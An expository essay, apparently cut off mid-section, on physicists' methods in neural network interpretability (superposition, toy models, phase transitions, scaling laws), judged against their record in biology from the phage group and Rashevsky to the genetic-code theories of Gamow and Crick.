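# Physicists in neural network interpretability, judged by their record in biology and economics

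## What interpretability is and what physicists bring to it

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internals produce its outputs. Neural networks are the systems behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI. Engineers choose a network's overall plan and its training data, but an automatic procedure sets the numbers inside it, often billions of them, so nobody can look up why it gave a particular answer. Physicists have been joining the field, where they look for symmetries, phase transitions and simple laws. They took the same habits into biology from the 1930s and into economics from the 1990s, long enough ago to see which of their ideas lasted. That record is extensive but imperfect evidence of what to expect from them in interpretability.

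### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation. It turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear rule. A common rule, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers that come out of a layer for a given input are its activations, and a neuron is a unit that produces one of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with every input.

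Training sets the network's weights by reducing the loss, a formula that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For a language model, the loss is higher when the model gave less probability to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step that way. The update rule is θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old)), where θ stands for all the weights together, ∇L for the slopes of the loss and η for the step size. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that an experimenter knows this rule exactly and can record every weight and activation during training, and they argue that the obstacle to understanding training is complexity rather than hidden information.

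Interpretability researchers try to describe these numbers in terms a person can follow. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. In an image model, it might be a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together perform an identifiable computation, such as combining curves and textures into a dog's head. "Feature" is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. They worked with the definition of a feature as a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a large enough network, which they admitted was slightly circular.

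Features and neurons often do not match one to one. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a small network with five features and only two dimensions to store them in. When all the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

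In the pentagon, neighbouring directions lie 72° apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the activations measure 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each of the two neighbouring directions, and −0.81 along each of the other two. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and a modest threshold removes the 0.31s, leaving only the active feature. But if two features that are not neighbours are active at that strength, the value is only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the absent feature between them, so the readout is wrong. The scheme is therefore useful only if such clashes are rare. If the five features occur independently and each is absent 90% of the time, two or more are active together on about 8% of inputs. Larger networks can fit in far more features, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

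Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Much of the field nevertheless came to treat superposition as the normal condition, and built second networks to separate the concepts mixed together in the first. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped produce the early evidence, changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he revisited cases such as a well-known neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and blamed flawed architectures and weak tools rather than superposition. In preliminary audits of one open language model, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations counted separately) have one main function, though he warned that the figure depends on the thresholds chosen. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,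 Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron was active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the Gospel writer John; in both cases it pushed the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Others are only partly persuaded, or not at all. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the number of active neurons rose about twentyfold, leaving many to interpret even if each one is interpretable. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something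 like superposition in the running total that a language model's layers add to, but not in the neurons themselves. Superposition has been fully worked out in a small example, but its extent in large models is an open question.

### Five habits of physics

A *toy model* is a system simplified so that people can understand it completely. The pendulum is a textbook example. If we treat it as a point weight on a weightless rod, ignore the air and assume small swings, Newton's laws give the time of one full swing as T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g the strength of gravity. A one-metre pendulum takes 2.0 seconds, whatever its weight. The formula is less accurate for large swings. If the weight swings out to 90° on either side, the true time is about 18% longer. Simon and colleagues compare the "deep linear network", which leaves out the non-linear rule between layers, to the oscillator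 and the hydrogen atom, because theorists can solve all three on paper.

One worry is that a small network may behave unlike a large one. In *What's the difference* (January 2026), Ziming Liu, writing as kindxiaoming, says that a phenomenon in a small model may grow with scale, shrink, or turn into a different phenomenon with the same cause. He is betting on growth and transformation, but he is unusually plain about what would count against his research programme, saying that he would side more firmly with the critics if everything turned out to shrink.

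*Symmetry and conserved quantities.* A symmetry is a change to a system that leaves a stated property of it the same. The laws that move a pendulum are the same today as tomorrow, and this symmetry implies a conserved quantity, a number that stays fixed while the rest of the system changes. For a weight of mass m at speed v and height h, that number is the energy, ½mv² + mgh. It lets us calculate that a weight released 10 centimetres above its lowest point must pass the bottom at 1.4 metres per second, without following the swing in between. Networks have symmetries too. Elhage and colleagues describe one in which applying any reversible linear transformation to a word's internal representation, then undoing it in the next set of weights, leaves the outputs unchanged. A single coordinate in that part of a network therefore has no special meaning. It makes sense to ask what one neuron represents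 only where a non-linear rule applied neuron by neuron breaks the symmetry.

*Phase transitions.* As an iron magnet is heated, its magnetism weakens, slowly and then steeply, until it vanishes at about 770 °C. This is a phase transition, an abrupt change in a system's collective behaviour as a control variable (here temperature) passes a threshold. The strength of the magnetisation is the order parameter, a measurable number that distinguishes one phase from the other. In the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet, each atom has an arrow that points up or down. Neighbouring arrows tend to line up, and heat disrupts their alignment. At the threshold, which is a critical point, patches of aligned arrows occur at every scale. Elhage and colleagues report a "phase change" in their own model, where small changes in how rare a feature is can switch how the network stores it. In physics, however,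 a true transition strictly occurs only in the limit of enormously many parts, so a steep curve from a small system may not be evidence of one.

*Power laws and universality.* In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, y = c·x^a, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. Kepler found that the length of a planet's year grows as its distance from the Sun to the power 1.5, so a planet four times as far out takes eight times as long to orbit. Near critical points, the magnetisation of certain magnets and the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour both vanish as power laws with an exponent of about 0.33, although the materials have almost nothing else in common. Physicists use the term universality when systems with different small-scale details show the same large-scale behaviour. The best-known power laws in AI are the scaling laws, which relate a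 model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Claims of universality in AI are more recent. Simon and colleagues cite image generators of different designs that produce near-identical pictures from the same starting noise, but they note that the apparent convergence of networks' internal representations depends on how one measures similarity.

Coarse-graining means replacing fine detail with fewer variables that still predict large-scale behaviour. A litre of air holds some 25 billion trillion molecules, but physicists can predict its large-scale behaviour using just pressure, volume and temperature. For example, halving the volume at a steady temperature doubles the pressure. Renormalization is the set of methods for tracking how a description changes as detail is removed. A network's loss is already a coarse variable, one number for billions of weights.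 The lost detail matters for interpretability, because a law for the average loss cannot explain why a model gave one particular answer, just as pressure cannot locate a particular molecule.

Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, argues that physics should help explain neural networks because they resemble physical systems. A cooling material lowers its energy as billions of particles move, and a network lowers its loss as billions of weights change. In both, he says, getting stuck at a high value is very unlikely, because every one of the many possible directions would have to lead uphill. The resemblance is incomplete, however, because the molecules of a gas are alike and follow the same few rules, whereas a network's weights depend on its training data. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet found a simple description of such data.

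### Who the physicists are

Some of these physicists are university researchers in a tradition that dates from the early 1980s and that the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics honoured. Their regular meeting places include the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, Aspen and the Les Houches summer school, according to Simon and colleagues. In March 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) supported a workshop on AI and the physical sciences. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)*, the resulting paper by Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues (2025), called the mathematical and physical sciences "uniquely situated" to pursue a science of AI. The workshop's organisers came from those sciences and could be expected to favour them.

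The Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), led by MIT, gives an idea of the scale of physicists' involvement in AI. It opened in 2020 with NSF money. MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute* reported in June 2026 that the NSF had renewed it for five years and raised its budget from $4 million to $4.98 million a year. Nearly 600 people applied for about 100 places at its 2026 summer school. Eight postdoctoral fellows had completed its programme, and three of them had secured faculty posts. IAIFI counts more than 300 papers, but these include work that uses AI to study particles and galaxies, so the figure overstates how much it has published on neural networks themselves. James Halverson, a physicist at the institute, told Northeastern University (2026) that the "less expected" half of its premise is that physics can help people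 understand AI.

The Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, which Ganguli directs, works entirely on that half. Harvard University's *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation* (August 2025) sets out the plan to treat AI as a complex physical system. The Simons Foundation lists 17 members, including Halverson. Not all are physicists; Yann LeCun, for example, is a computer scientist. The foundation offers such collaborations up to $2 million a year for four years.

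The AI companies also employ physicists, some in top positions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a Princeton thesis on the collective behaviour of neural circuits, and his co-founder Jared Kaplan spent the first 15 years of his career as an academic theoretical physicist, according to the Hertz Foundation, which funded Amodei's studies. A Chinese article, *这届AI大佬，都是学物理的* (roughly, "This generation of AI bosses all studied physics"), by 周 (2026), names a third founder who trained in theoretical physics, Sam McCandlish, and quotes Amodei recalling that many in the founding group were current or former physicists. All three men co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition* with 13 others. Younger researchers are making the same move. Yao (2025), in *My infant year as an AI researcher*, describes leaving a postdoctoral post at Berkeley for Anthropic and then Google DeepMind, mostly to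 find a field with more chances for young people.

### Two styles, and three questions

People in the field often contrast a "biological" style of interpretability with a "physical" one. The biological style catalogues the features and circuits in a particular model and traces how they work together, much as a biologist maps cells and pathways. The physical style looks for general laws, preferably quantitative, that hold across many models and leave out most of the parts. Simon and colleagues make this distinction and expect the two styles to help each other, though others have argued since 2024 about which deserves the effort. The labels fit methods better than people's backgrounds, since physicists at Anthropic helped start the cataloguing. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have recently become less interested in complete catalogues. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*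 (Smith) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards detecting and explaining misbehaviour in current models.

The same three questions apply to a theory of the genetic code, a model of stock prices and a law of network training: which habit the physicists used, what would have shown it wrong, and what happened. For the pendulum, the habit was the toy model. The formula would have been shown wrong if a heavy weight and a light one had swung with different periods on equal rods. They swing with the same period, and the formula differs from measurement only at wide swings, by the amount that the full theory predicts.

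## Physicists enter biology, 1935 to 1953

Max Delbrück and Nicolas Rashevsky were theoretical physicists who turned to biology before the Second World War, partly with Rockefeller funding. Delbrück studied the simplest reproducing thing he could find and won a Nobel Prize. Rashevsky wrote equations for an idealised cell, and biologists came to neglect him. Both men simplified drastically, so simplifying alone cannot explain why their results were received so differently. Other physicists supplied instruments, which did not need a correct theory of life to work.

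### The phage group

Delbrück's first work in biology was a 1935 paper on X-rays and mutation, written in Berlin with the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and the radiation physicist Karl Zimmer. He contributed a quantum mechanical model of the gene, according to Genes to Genomes, the blog of the Genetics Society of America. He treated the gene as a molecule, and a mutation as its jump from one stable arrangement of atoms to another. Two years later he moved to the California Institute of Technology, where the biochemist Emory Ellis was already growing bacteriophages, or phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

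Phages are among the simplest systems for studying heredity. One particle enters a bacterium, and roughly half an hour later the cell bursts and releases about a hundred copies. Phages are also easy to count, because each particle on a dish full of bacteria leaves a clear spot visible to the naked eye.

Delbrück also organised other phage researchers. After his first phage experiments, with Ellis, he teamed up with Salvador Luria, an Italian doctor who had read the 1935 paper while dabbling in physics in Rome. The chemist Alfred Hershey joined them in 1943. In 1944 Delbrück got his colleagues to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, grown in one strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, so that laboratories could compare results. From 1945 a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, on Long Island, taught the methods to newcomers, many of them physicists. The three men showed that phages have more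 than one gene and can exchange genes, and they shared the 1969 Nobel Prize for this work, according to Live Science.

### The fluctuation test

When a virus attacks a dense culture of bacteria, the liquid clears within hours as the cells die. Later it often turns cloudy again with resistant bacteria, whose descendants stay resistant. Either contact with the virus had made a few cells resistant, or a few were resistant beforehand. Biologists couldn't check directly, because the only way to identify a resistant cell was to expose it to the virus. Mathematical models were also used to support the wrong answer. Robert Robbins, introducing a 2001 edition of Luria and Delbrück's paper, recalls that the physical chemist Cyril Hinshelwood had models that supposedly proved inherited changes in bacteria to be shifts in chemical equilibrium, with no genes involved.

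Luria was trying to measure the proportion of resistant cells, but his results varied wildly from day to day. At a faculty dance in February 1943, he watched a colleague lose dimes to a slot machine and then hit the jackpot. It occurred to him that the variation itself might be the answer. *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943) turned this idea into a test. A footnote credits the theory to Delbrück and the experiments to Luria.

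If contact with the virus induces resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, independently of its relatives, and the number of survivors per culture follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of k survivors is μ^k·e^(−μ)/k!, where μ is the mean. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is also μ.

If resistance instead arises by random mutation while the culture is growing, a mutation in the last round of division leaves one resistant cell, while a mutation ten rounds earlier leaves about a thousand. Early mutations leave more resistant cells but are rarer, because there are fewer cells to mutate, so on average each generation contributes equally to the final count. But the early generations' share comes from a few mutations that each leave many resistant descendants. Most cultures should therefore have few resistant cells or none, and an occasional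 one should have hundreds.

Luria grew sets of cultures in parallel, each from a few hundred bacteria or fewer, and spread them on dishes coated with virus. As a control, he took ten samples from a single culture. Their mean colony count was 16.7 and the variance was 15, about equal, as random sampling requires, so the counting method added no variation. But in one experiment with 87 separate cultures, the mean was 28.6 and the variance was 6,431. The last column below gives the Poisson expectation for that mean.

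| Resistant bacteria in a culture | Cultures found | Cultures expected if exposure induces resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 0 |
| 1 | 17 | 0 |
| 2–5 | 12 | 0 |
| 6–20 | 11 | about 5 |
| 21–100 | 12 | about 82 |
| 101–500 | 6 | 0 |

If the number of resistant cells per culture followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 28.6, the chance that any one culture had none would be less than one in a trillion, but a third of the cultures had none.

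The third of cultures with no resistant cells also gives the mutation rate. The number of mutations per culture, unlike the number of resistant cells, should follow a Poisson distribution, so the share of cultures with no mutation is p₀ = e^(−m), where m is the mean number of mutations per culture. Here p₀ = 29/87, so m = ln 3 = 1.10. Each culture ended with 2.4 × 10⁸ bacteria, and dividing m by that number gives 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ mutations per bacterium per unit of time. Luria and Delbrück's unit of time was the division time divided by ln 2, so we multiply by ln 2, or 0.69, to get 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ mutations per division, about one in 300 million. We can also use m to predict how many cultures should have exactly one resistant cell. Half of all mutations should occur in the last round of division, so the prediction is 87 × (m/2) × e^(−m), or 16 cultures, compared with the 17 Luria found.

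The fit was worse for large counts. For C cultures that each reach N cells, with mutation rate a, the theory predicts that the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is about √C/ln(aNC). For the 87 cultures, this gives 1.5, and a Poisson distribution would give 0.19, but the measured ratio was 2.8. The spread was larger than the mutation theory predicted in all but one of Luria and Delbrück's experiments, and their estimate of the mutation rate from the average count was about five times higher than their first estimate. They attributed this to an excess of early mutations, and suggested that fast-growing cells might mutate more often.

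The counts showed only that resistant cells come in groups, and shared ancestry was the simplest explanation. Joshua and Esther Lederberg supplied the missing evidence in 1952. They pressed velvet onto a dish of colonies to print copies of it, exposed only the copies to virus, and used them to locate resistant bacteria on the original dish, which had never been exposed. Luria and Delbrück had also left open whether their result was general. It has held for the case they studied but does not hold generally. In 2007 Rodolphe Barrangou and colleagues showed that some bacteria acquire heritable immunity from an infection by storing a fragment of the virus's DNA in their own.

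### What the seven phages could not reveal

A drawback of the agreement on T1 to T7 was that all seven phages kill the cells they infect. Other phages can lie dormant inside a bacterium, which passes them on to its descendants. Occasionally one of those descendants bursts and releases new particles. Bacteriologists in Brussels, Melbourne and Paris had described this condition, lysogeny, between the wars. Delbrück did not believe in it and suspected that stray virus contaminating the liquid was infecting a few cells at a time. He knew of the idea, since he and Luria had looked for virus in their resistant strains, found none, and classed the strains as non-lysogenic.

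André Lwoff, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, settled the matter in 1949 and 1950 by working with single cells. He and Antoinette Gutmann kept one bacterium in a tiny drop of liquid, removed a daughter cell after each division, and tested the fluid for virus. They found none through 19 divisions, yet the descendants could still produce it, so the cells had to be inheriting the virus. Lwoff's group then found that ultraviolet light could make nearly every cell in such a culture burst and release phage. Delbrück gave up his objection. The phages he had chosen were excellent for studying viruses that kill at once, but work on them could not have revealed viruses that lie dormant in their hosts.

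### The search for new laws of life

Delbrück chose phages partly for convenience and partly because he hoped that the simplest reproducing system would quickly lead to a contradiction with known physics, as the hydrogen atom had. In 1932 he had heard Niels Bohr lecture in Copenhagen on "Light and Life". In quantum physics, an experiment that fixes an electron's position rules out one that fixes its momentum, and Bohr called the two descriptions complementary, meaning that both are necessary but never available together. He suggested that life might similarly have to be accepted as a basic fact that physics cannot derive, because tracking every atom in an animal would kill it. In 1949 Delbrück was still urging physicists to look for a contradiction.

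The paradox Delbrück expected never appeared. After James Watson and Francis Crick proposed the double helix in 1953, the copying of genes looked like ordinary chemistry, in which each strand serves as the template for a new partner, and Delbrück's idea became unnecessary. He had never specified what the paradox would be, so it is hard to say what measurement would have refuted the idea. The prediction failed, but without it he might never have taken up phages.

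Erwin Schrödinger, a founder of quantum mechanics, brought Delbrück's model of the gene to a large readership in *What Is Life?* (1944). He asked how something as small as a gene can stay the same for centuries while heat jostles its atoms. The answer was that a molecule changes its arrangement only when the jostling supplies enough energy at once. The average wait is t = τ·e^(W/kT), where W is the energy needed, kT measures the typical energy of heat motion, and τ is about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. The wait is about a tenth of a second when W is 30 times kT, and about 36,000 years when W is 60 times kT. Chemical bonds of ordinary strength can therefore keep a gene stable without any vital force.

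Schrödinger was also right that a gene must be an "aperiodic crystal", his term for a solid whose parts do not simply repeat. A salt crystal can store almost no information because it repeats one pattern, but a short sequence of varied parts can store a lot. For example, three symbols in groups of up to ten give 88,572 combinations. He called the hereditary material a "code-script", an idea that physicists tried to make exact after 1953.

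Other parts of Schrödinger's book were wrong. He repeated the common view that genes were probably proteins. He used X-ray experiments to estimate that a gene contains about a thousand atoms, but a modest gene of a thousand base pairs has about 65,000. The estimate depended on X-rays causing mutations by direct hits, but much of the damage comes from fragments of water molecules that the rays break apart. He also described the chromosomes as both the plan and the builder. In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann separated the two in a design for a self-reproducing machine. Lamm compares this machine to a living cell in *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders*. The machine uses its list of instructions to build a new machine, and separately copies the list without interpreting it, much as a cell copies its DNA. Schrödinger, like Delbrück, also expected living matter to involve laws of physics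 that nobody yet knew.

The crystallographer Max Perutz concluded in 1987 that the true parts of Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* were not original, and that most of the original parts were already known to be false when the book appeared. That may be a fair judgement of the science, but Watson, Crick and the physicist Maurice Wilkins all credited the book with drawing them towards the study of genes.

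### Rashevsky's droplets

Rashevsky came to the study of cells from industrial physics. In the late 1920s he was studying droplets suspended in liquids at Westinghouse in Pittsburgh, and he noticed that growing droplets split when they reached a certain size. According to his student, whose account Abraham (2004) relays in *Nicolas Rashevsky's Mathematical Biophysics*, Rashevsky then asked a biologist at a social occasion whether cells divide in the same way. The biologist replied that nobody knew how cells divide, and that nobody could know, because this was biology.

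Rashevsky's model began with a spherical drop of radius r in a liquid containing food at concentration n₀. Food enters through the surface at a rate of 4πr²h(n₀ − n), where n is the concentration inside and h is a constant. The drop consumes food throughout its volume at a rate of (4/3)πr³qn, where q is another constant. When the two rates balance, n = n₀/(1 + qr/3h). The larger the drop, the lower the concentration inside, because volume grows faster than surface. Surface tension resists division, since two equal spheres have 26% more surface than one sphere of the same total volume. Rashevsky argued that forces arising from the drop's metabolism oppose surface tension and exceed it above a critical size, so that a slight distortion grows until the drop splits.

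Rashevsky's comparison of a cell to a drop was reasonable, and the physiologist Ralph Lillie made it too. But Rashevsky's papers didn't deal with any particular cells, whereas Lillie went on to put sea urchin eggs into diluted seawater, cyanide and salt solutions and record how many burst at each stage of division.

In 1934 Rashevsky presented the theory at a Cold Spring Harbor symposium on growth. His paper, *Physico-Mathematical Aspects of Cellular Multiplication and Development*, opened by praising the new instruments that had made the properties of cells measurable, but its own approach was mathematical. The geneticist Charles Davenport objected that most cells are not spheres before they divide. Rashevsky answered that one has to study simple cases first. At the same meeting the mathematician E. B. Wilson offered some "axioms", quoted by Lamm, including that "science need not be mathematical"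 and that a subject is not scientific just because it is mathematical. Wilson did leave room for attempts at "fundamental rational analysis", as opposed to fitting curves to data.

Rashevsky did not follow this suggestion. In *Foundations of Mathematical Biophysics*, also from 1934, he compared biologists who disliked mathematics to practical engineers who dislike pure science. Two years later he wrote that his field was interesting partly for its "internal logical consistency and beauty". The biochemist Kaj Linderstrøm-Lang, who assessed his work for the Rockefeller Foundation, noticed that when the argument could proceed in more than one way, Rashevsky increasingly tended to choose the mathematically simpler one. He also found one of the forces acting on the droplet too vague.

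Abraham thinks Rashevsky had little influence mainly because he had little contact with experiments and seldom used his theories to predict anything. Comparing him with other theorists of the time supports her view. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra modelled predators and prey almost as crudely, and Volterra treated their meetings like collisions between gas molecules. But their equations predicted how the two populations would change, and Volterra rejected models that nobody could check against data. Rashevsky's theory of nerves also supports it. The theory held that a nerve fires when an exciting substance outweighs an inhibiting one, and that both respond to the applied current. The neurophysiologist Bernard Katz saw little fundamental difference between this theory and one by A. V. Hill, except that Hill had tested his extensively.

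Shmailov (2016), in *Intellectual Pursuits of Nicolas Rashevsky*, puts more weight on Rashevsky's position as an outsider who moved too freely between subjects. He worked on cell division, snakes, city sizes and driving, and his former student Alvin Weinberg thought this range kept him from testing any one model decisively. Politics and money also hurt him. Scientific doubts about his work were already 20 years old, though, when his group at the University of Chicago lost most of its staff in the mid-1950s, after he refused to dismiss members accused of communist sympathies.

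Not all biologists rejected him. In 1950 Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation guessed that of 20 well-informed scientists, five would have no use for the work and 15 would want someone to support it. In 1943 experimenters tested a version of the theory by timing the division of sea urchin eggs. But the theory was wrong about animal cells. From the late 1960s, microscopists found that a ring of protein filaments tightens around the middle of the cell and pinches it in two, a mechanism that could not be derived by treating the cell as a drop of liquid.

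Rashevsky's lasting contribution was the field he organised. He started a journal, now the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biology*, and trained students in a subject that had no other academic home. In 1943 the journal published Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's model of the brain as a network of simple on-off units, a forerunner of today's neural networks. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky found Rashevsky's book by chance in a college library, and describes its strong effect on him in Web of Stories' *The influence of Nicholas Rashevsky's mathematical biophysics*.

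In 1934 the biologist W. J. V. Osterhout assessed Rashevsky and called him ignorant of biology, but still favoured encouraging him, provided that he worked with a competent biologist. Delbrück had such a partner in Luria, and an experiment whose result could have contradicted him within days of setting up the cultures. The two camps also disagreed about what an explanation is for, which American Scientist (2002) describes as a theme of the historian Evelyn Fox Keller's book *Making Sense of Life*.

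### Instruments from physics

Abraham writes that most physicists who entered biology in these years brought apparatus rather than theories, and mentions electrophoresis (sorting molecules by how they move in an electric field) and X-ray diffraction. X-ray diffraction mattered most for research on the gene. By 1913, William and Lawrence Bragg had worked out that X-rays reflected from successive layers of atoms in a crystal reinforce each other only when nλ = 2d·sin θ, where λ is the wavelength, d the distance between layers, θ the angle between the beam and the layers, and n a whole number. With X-rays of 0.154 nanometres, a strong spot 26° from the direct beam means that some structure in the sample repeats every 0.34 nanometres.

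At King's College London in 1952, Rosalind Franklin, a physical chemist, and her student Raymond Gosling took X-ray photographs of DNA in which the spots form a cross, the pattern a helix produces. The spacings showed one full turn every 3.4 nanometres and one step every 0.34 nanometres, so ten steps per turn. Franklin's measurements also implied that a DNA molecule looks the same after half a turn about an axis at right angles to its length. Francis Crick, who had trained as a physicist, realised that this requires two strands running in opposite directions.

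The photographs could not show how the strands fit together. To work that out, Watson and Crick needed chemistry, including the correct shapes of the four bases and Erwin Chargaff's finding that DNA contains equal amounts of adenine and thymine, and of guanine and cytosine. But an X-ray measurement was just as useful to a crystallographer who thought biology was plain chemistry as to one who hoped for new laws.

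Physics also supplied the radioactive isotopes that Hershey and Martha Chase used in 1952 to trace which parts of a phage enter a bacterium. They labelled the DNA with phosphorus and the protein with sulphur, let the phages infect, and shook the empty coats loose in a kitchen blender. Most of the phosphorus had entered the cells, while most of the sulphur stayed outside, which was strong evidence that genes were made of DNA. In the double helix model, published a year later, the bases could come in any order along each strand, and within months the physicist George Gamow was guessing how that order might specify a protein.

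## Theories of the genetic code, 1954 to 1966

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, but DNA has only four bases. If each base specified one amino acid, DNA could specify only four. Pairs of bases allow 4 × 4 = 16, still too few. Triplets allow 64, far more than a cell needs. In the 1950s, physicists, chemists and mathematicians tried to deduce the rule matching bases to amino acids by pure reasoning. Several of the codes they proposed specified exactly 20 amino acids, but all of those codes were wrong.

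### Gamow's diamonds

In October 1953 Gamow, a cosmologist, wrote to the chemist Linus Pauling that he had been trying since June to see how a long number written with four different digits could determine a word in a 20-letter alphabet. *'Genetic Coding' Reconsidered* (Stegmann, 2015) quotes the letter. Gamow published his answer the next year in *Possible relation between deoxyribonucleic acid and protein structures* (Gamow, 1954).

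Gamow supposed that amino acids line up directly on the DNA and fit into diamond-shaped holes between the bases. Each hole has a base at each of its four corners. The left and right bases are partners across the double helix, so they must be A with T or C with G, in either order, which makes four possibilities. The top and bottom bases can each be any of the four, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 kinds of hole. Gamow then assumed that swapping left and right, or top and bottom, makes no difference to which amino acid fits. This reduces the four ordered pairs on the left and right to two. It reduces the 16 ordered pairs at the top and bottom to ten, four with the same base twice and six with two different bases. That leaves 2 × 10 = 20 distinct kinds of hole.

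The holes also seemed to be the right distance apart. Successive amino acids in a stretched protein are about 0.37 nanometres apart, close to the 0.34 between steps in DNA, so Gamow could fit one amino acid to each step. Each hole depended on three successive positions in the DNA, and the next hole shared two of them. Codes of this kind are called overlapping. The biologist Sydney Brenner, who was starting to work on the problem himself, recalls in *Overlapping triplet code*, a recorded interview, that people thought "the magic number had been reached".

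The number 20 came from Gamow's theory, not from a measurement. Roth writes in *Deciphering the Genetic Code* that Gamow took a list of the 25 most common amino acids and kept the first 20, because his code had room for 20. Some of his choices were wrong. Watson and Crick responded with their own list of 20, which is the one in today's textbooks. Roth attributes their success to intuition and luck, since nobody then had biochemical grounds for choosing exactly those 20.

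### How protein sequences ruled out overlapping codes

In 1955, Crick argued against the diamond code in a note for the RNA Tie Club, an informal group that Gamow had founded to work out the genetic code and whose members circulated speculative papers. Crick drew on the few protein sequences that chemists had determined by then.

In the diamond code, changing one base always changes at least two neighbouring amino acids, because the base is a top or bottom corner for the holes on either side. Yet the insulin of sheep and cattle differs in a single amino acid. The code's symmetries also mean that any given amino acid can have at most one kind of amino acid on both sides of it, but tyrosine occurs between two serines and also between two leucines.

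These arguments ruled out Gamow's code, but there were many other ways to assign overlapping triplets to amino acids. Brenner recalls a computer specialist's estimate that checking them all would have needed a computer a million times more powerful than any available, running since the last days of Rome. He explains the shortcut he found in Web of Stories' *Overlapping triplet code*. If triplets overlap by two bases, four bases determine two adjacent amino acids. There are 4⁴ = 256 strings of four bases but 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs of amino acids, so any such code must make at least 144 pairs impossible. Too few sequences were known to show that all 400 pairs occur, so at first Brenner could argue only that the variety already seen made an overlapping code unlikely.

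Brenner's published proof, in 1957, needed less data and did not depend on knowing which amino acid any triplet coded for. In an overlapping code, only four triplets can follow a given triplet, because the next triplet shares two of its three bases with the first. An amino acid that has, say, 17 different neighbours on one side must have at least five triplets of its own. Brenner worked out this minimum for each amino acid from the known sequences and added up the results. The total was 70, which ruled out every overlapping triplet code because there are only 64 triplets.

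Crick also guessed correctly in his 1955 note that a small "adaptor" molecule carries each amino acid into place, and that the amino acids do not fit directly against the DNA or RNA. Biochemists later found the adaptors, now called transfer RNAs.

### A code without commas

If triplets do not overlap, a cell must be able to tell where each one begins. RNA, the copy of the DNA from which cells make proteins, has the base U in place of T. The RNA sequence GACCUG consists of the triplets GAC and CUG, but starting one base late gives ACC, and starting two bases late gives CCU. In *Comma-less Codes* (May 1956), Crick, Griffith and Orgel considered two solutions. The cell might add amino acids in order from one end. Or perhaps only some triplets stand for amino acids, and reading from the wrong place always gives triplets that do not. They had no evidence for or against the first solution, and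 worked out the second.

If amino acids can follow one another in any order, then whenever two meaningful triplets stand side by side, the two triplets that straddle the join must be meaningless. AAA followed by AAA is AAAAAA, which reads as AAA from any starting point. So AAA, CCC, GGG and UUU cannot have meanings, which leaves 60 triplets.

Any of the 60 triplets can also follow itself. ACG twice is ACGACG, which contains CGA and GAC across the join, so if ACG has a meaning, CGA and GAC cannot. Moving the first letter to the end turns each of these three triplets into another. The 60 triplets fall into 20 such groups of three, and at most one triplet in each group can have a meaning, so a comma-free code can specify at most 20 amino acids.

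It might have specified fewer, because triplets from different groups can also clash. But Crick, Griffith and Orgel found a selection that avoids every clash. If the bases are put in a fixed order, say A, C, G, U, the selection consists of every triplet whose middle base comes later in the order than its first base and no earlier than its third. There are 2 such triplets with C in the middle (1 × 2), 6 with G (2 × 3) and 12 with U (3 × 4), which makes 20.

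A triplet that straddles the join between two meaningful triplets always breaks the rule, so it has no meaning. If it begins with the last two letters of one meaningful triplet, its middle letter does not come later than its first letter. If it ends with the first two letters of the next, its third letter comes later than its middle letter.

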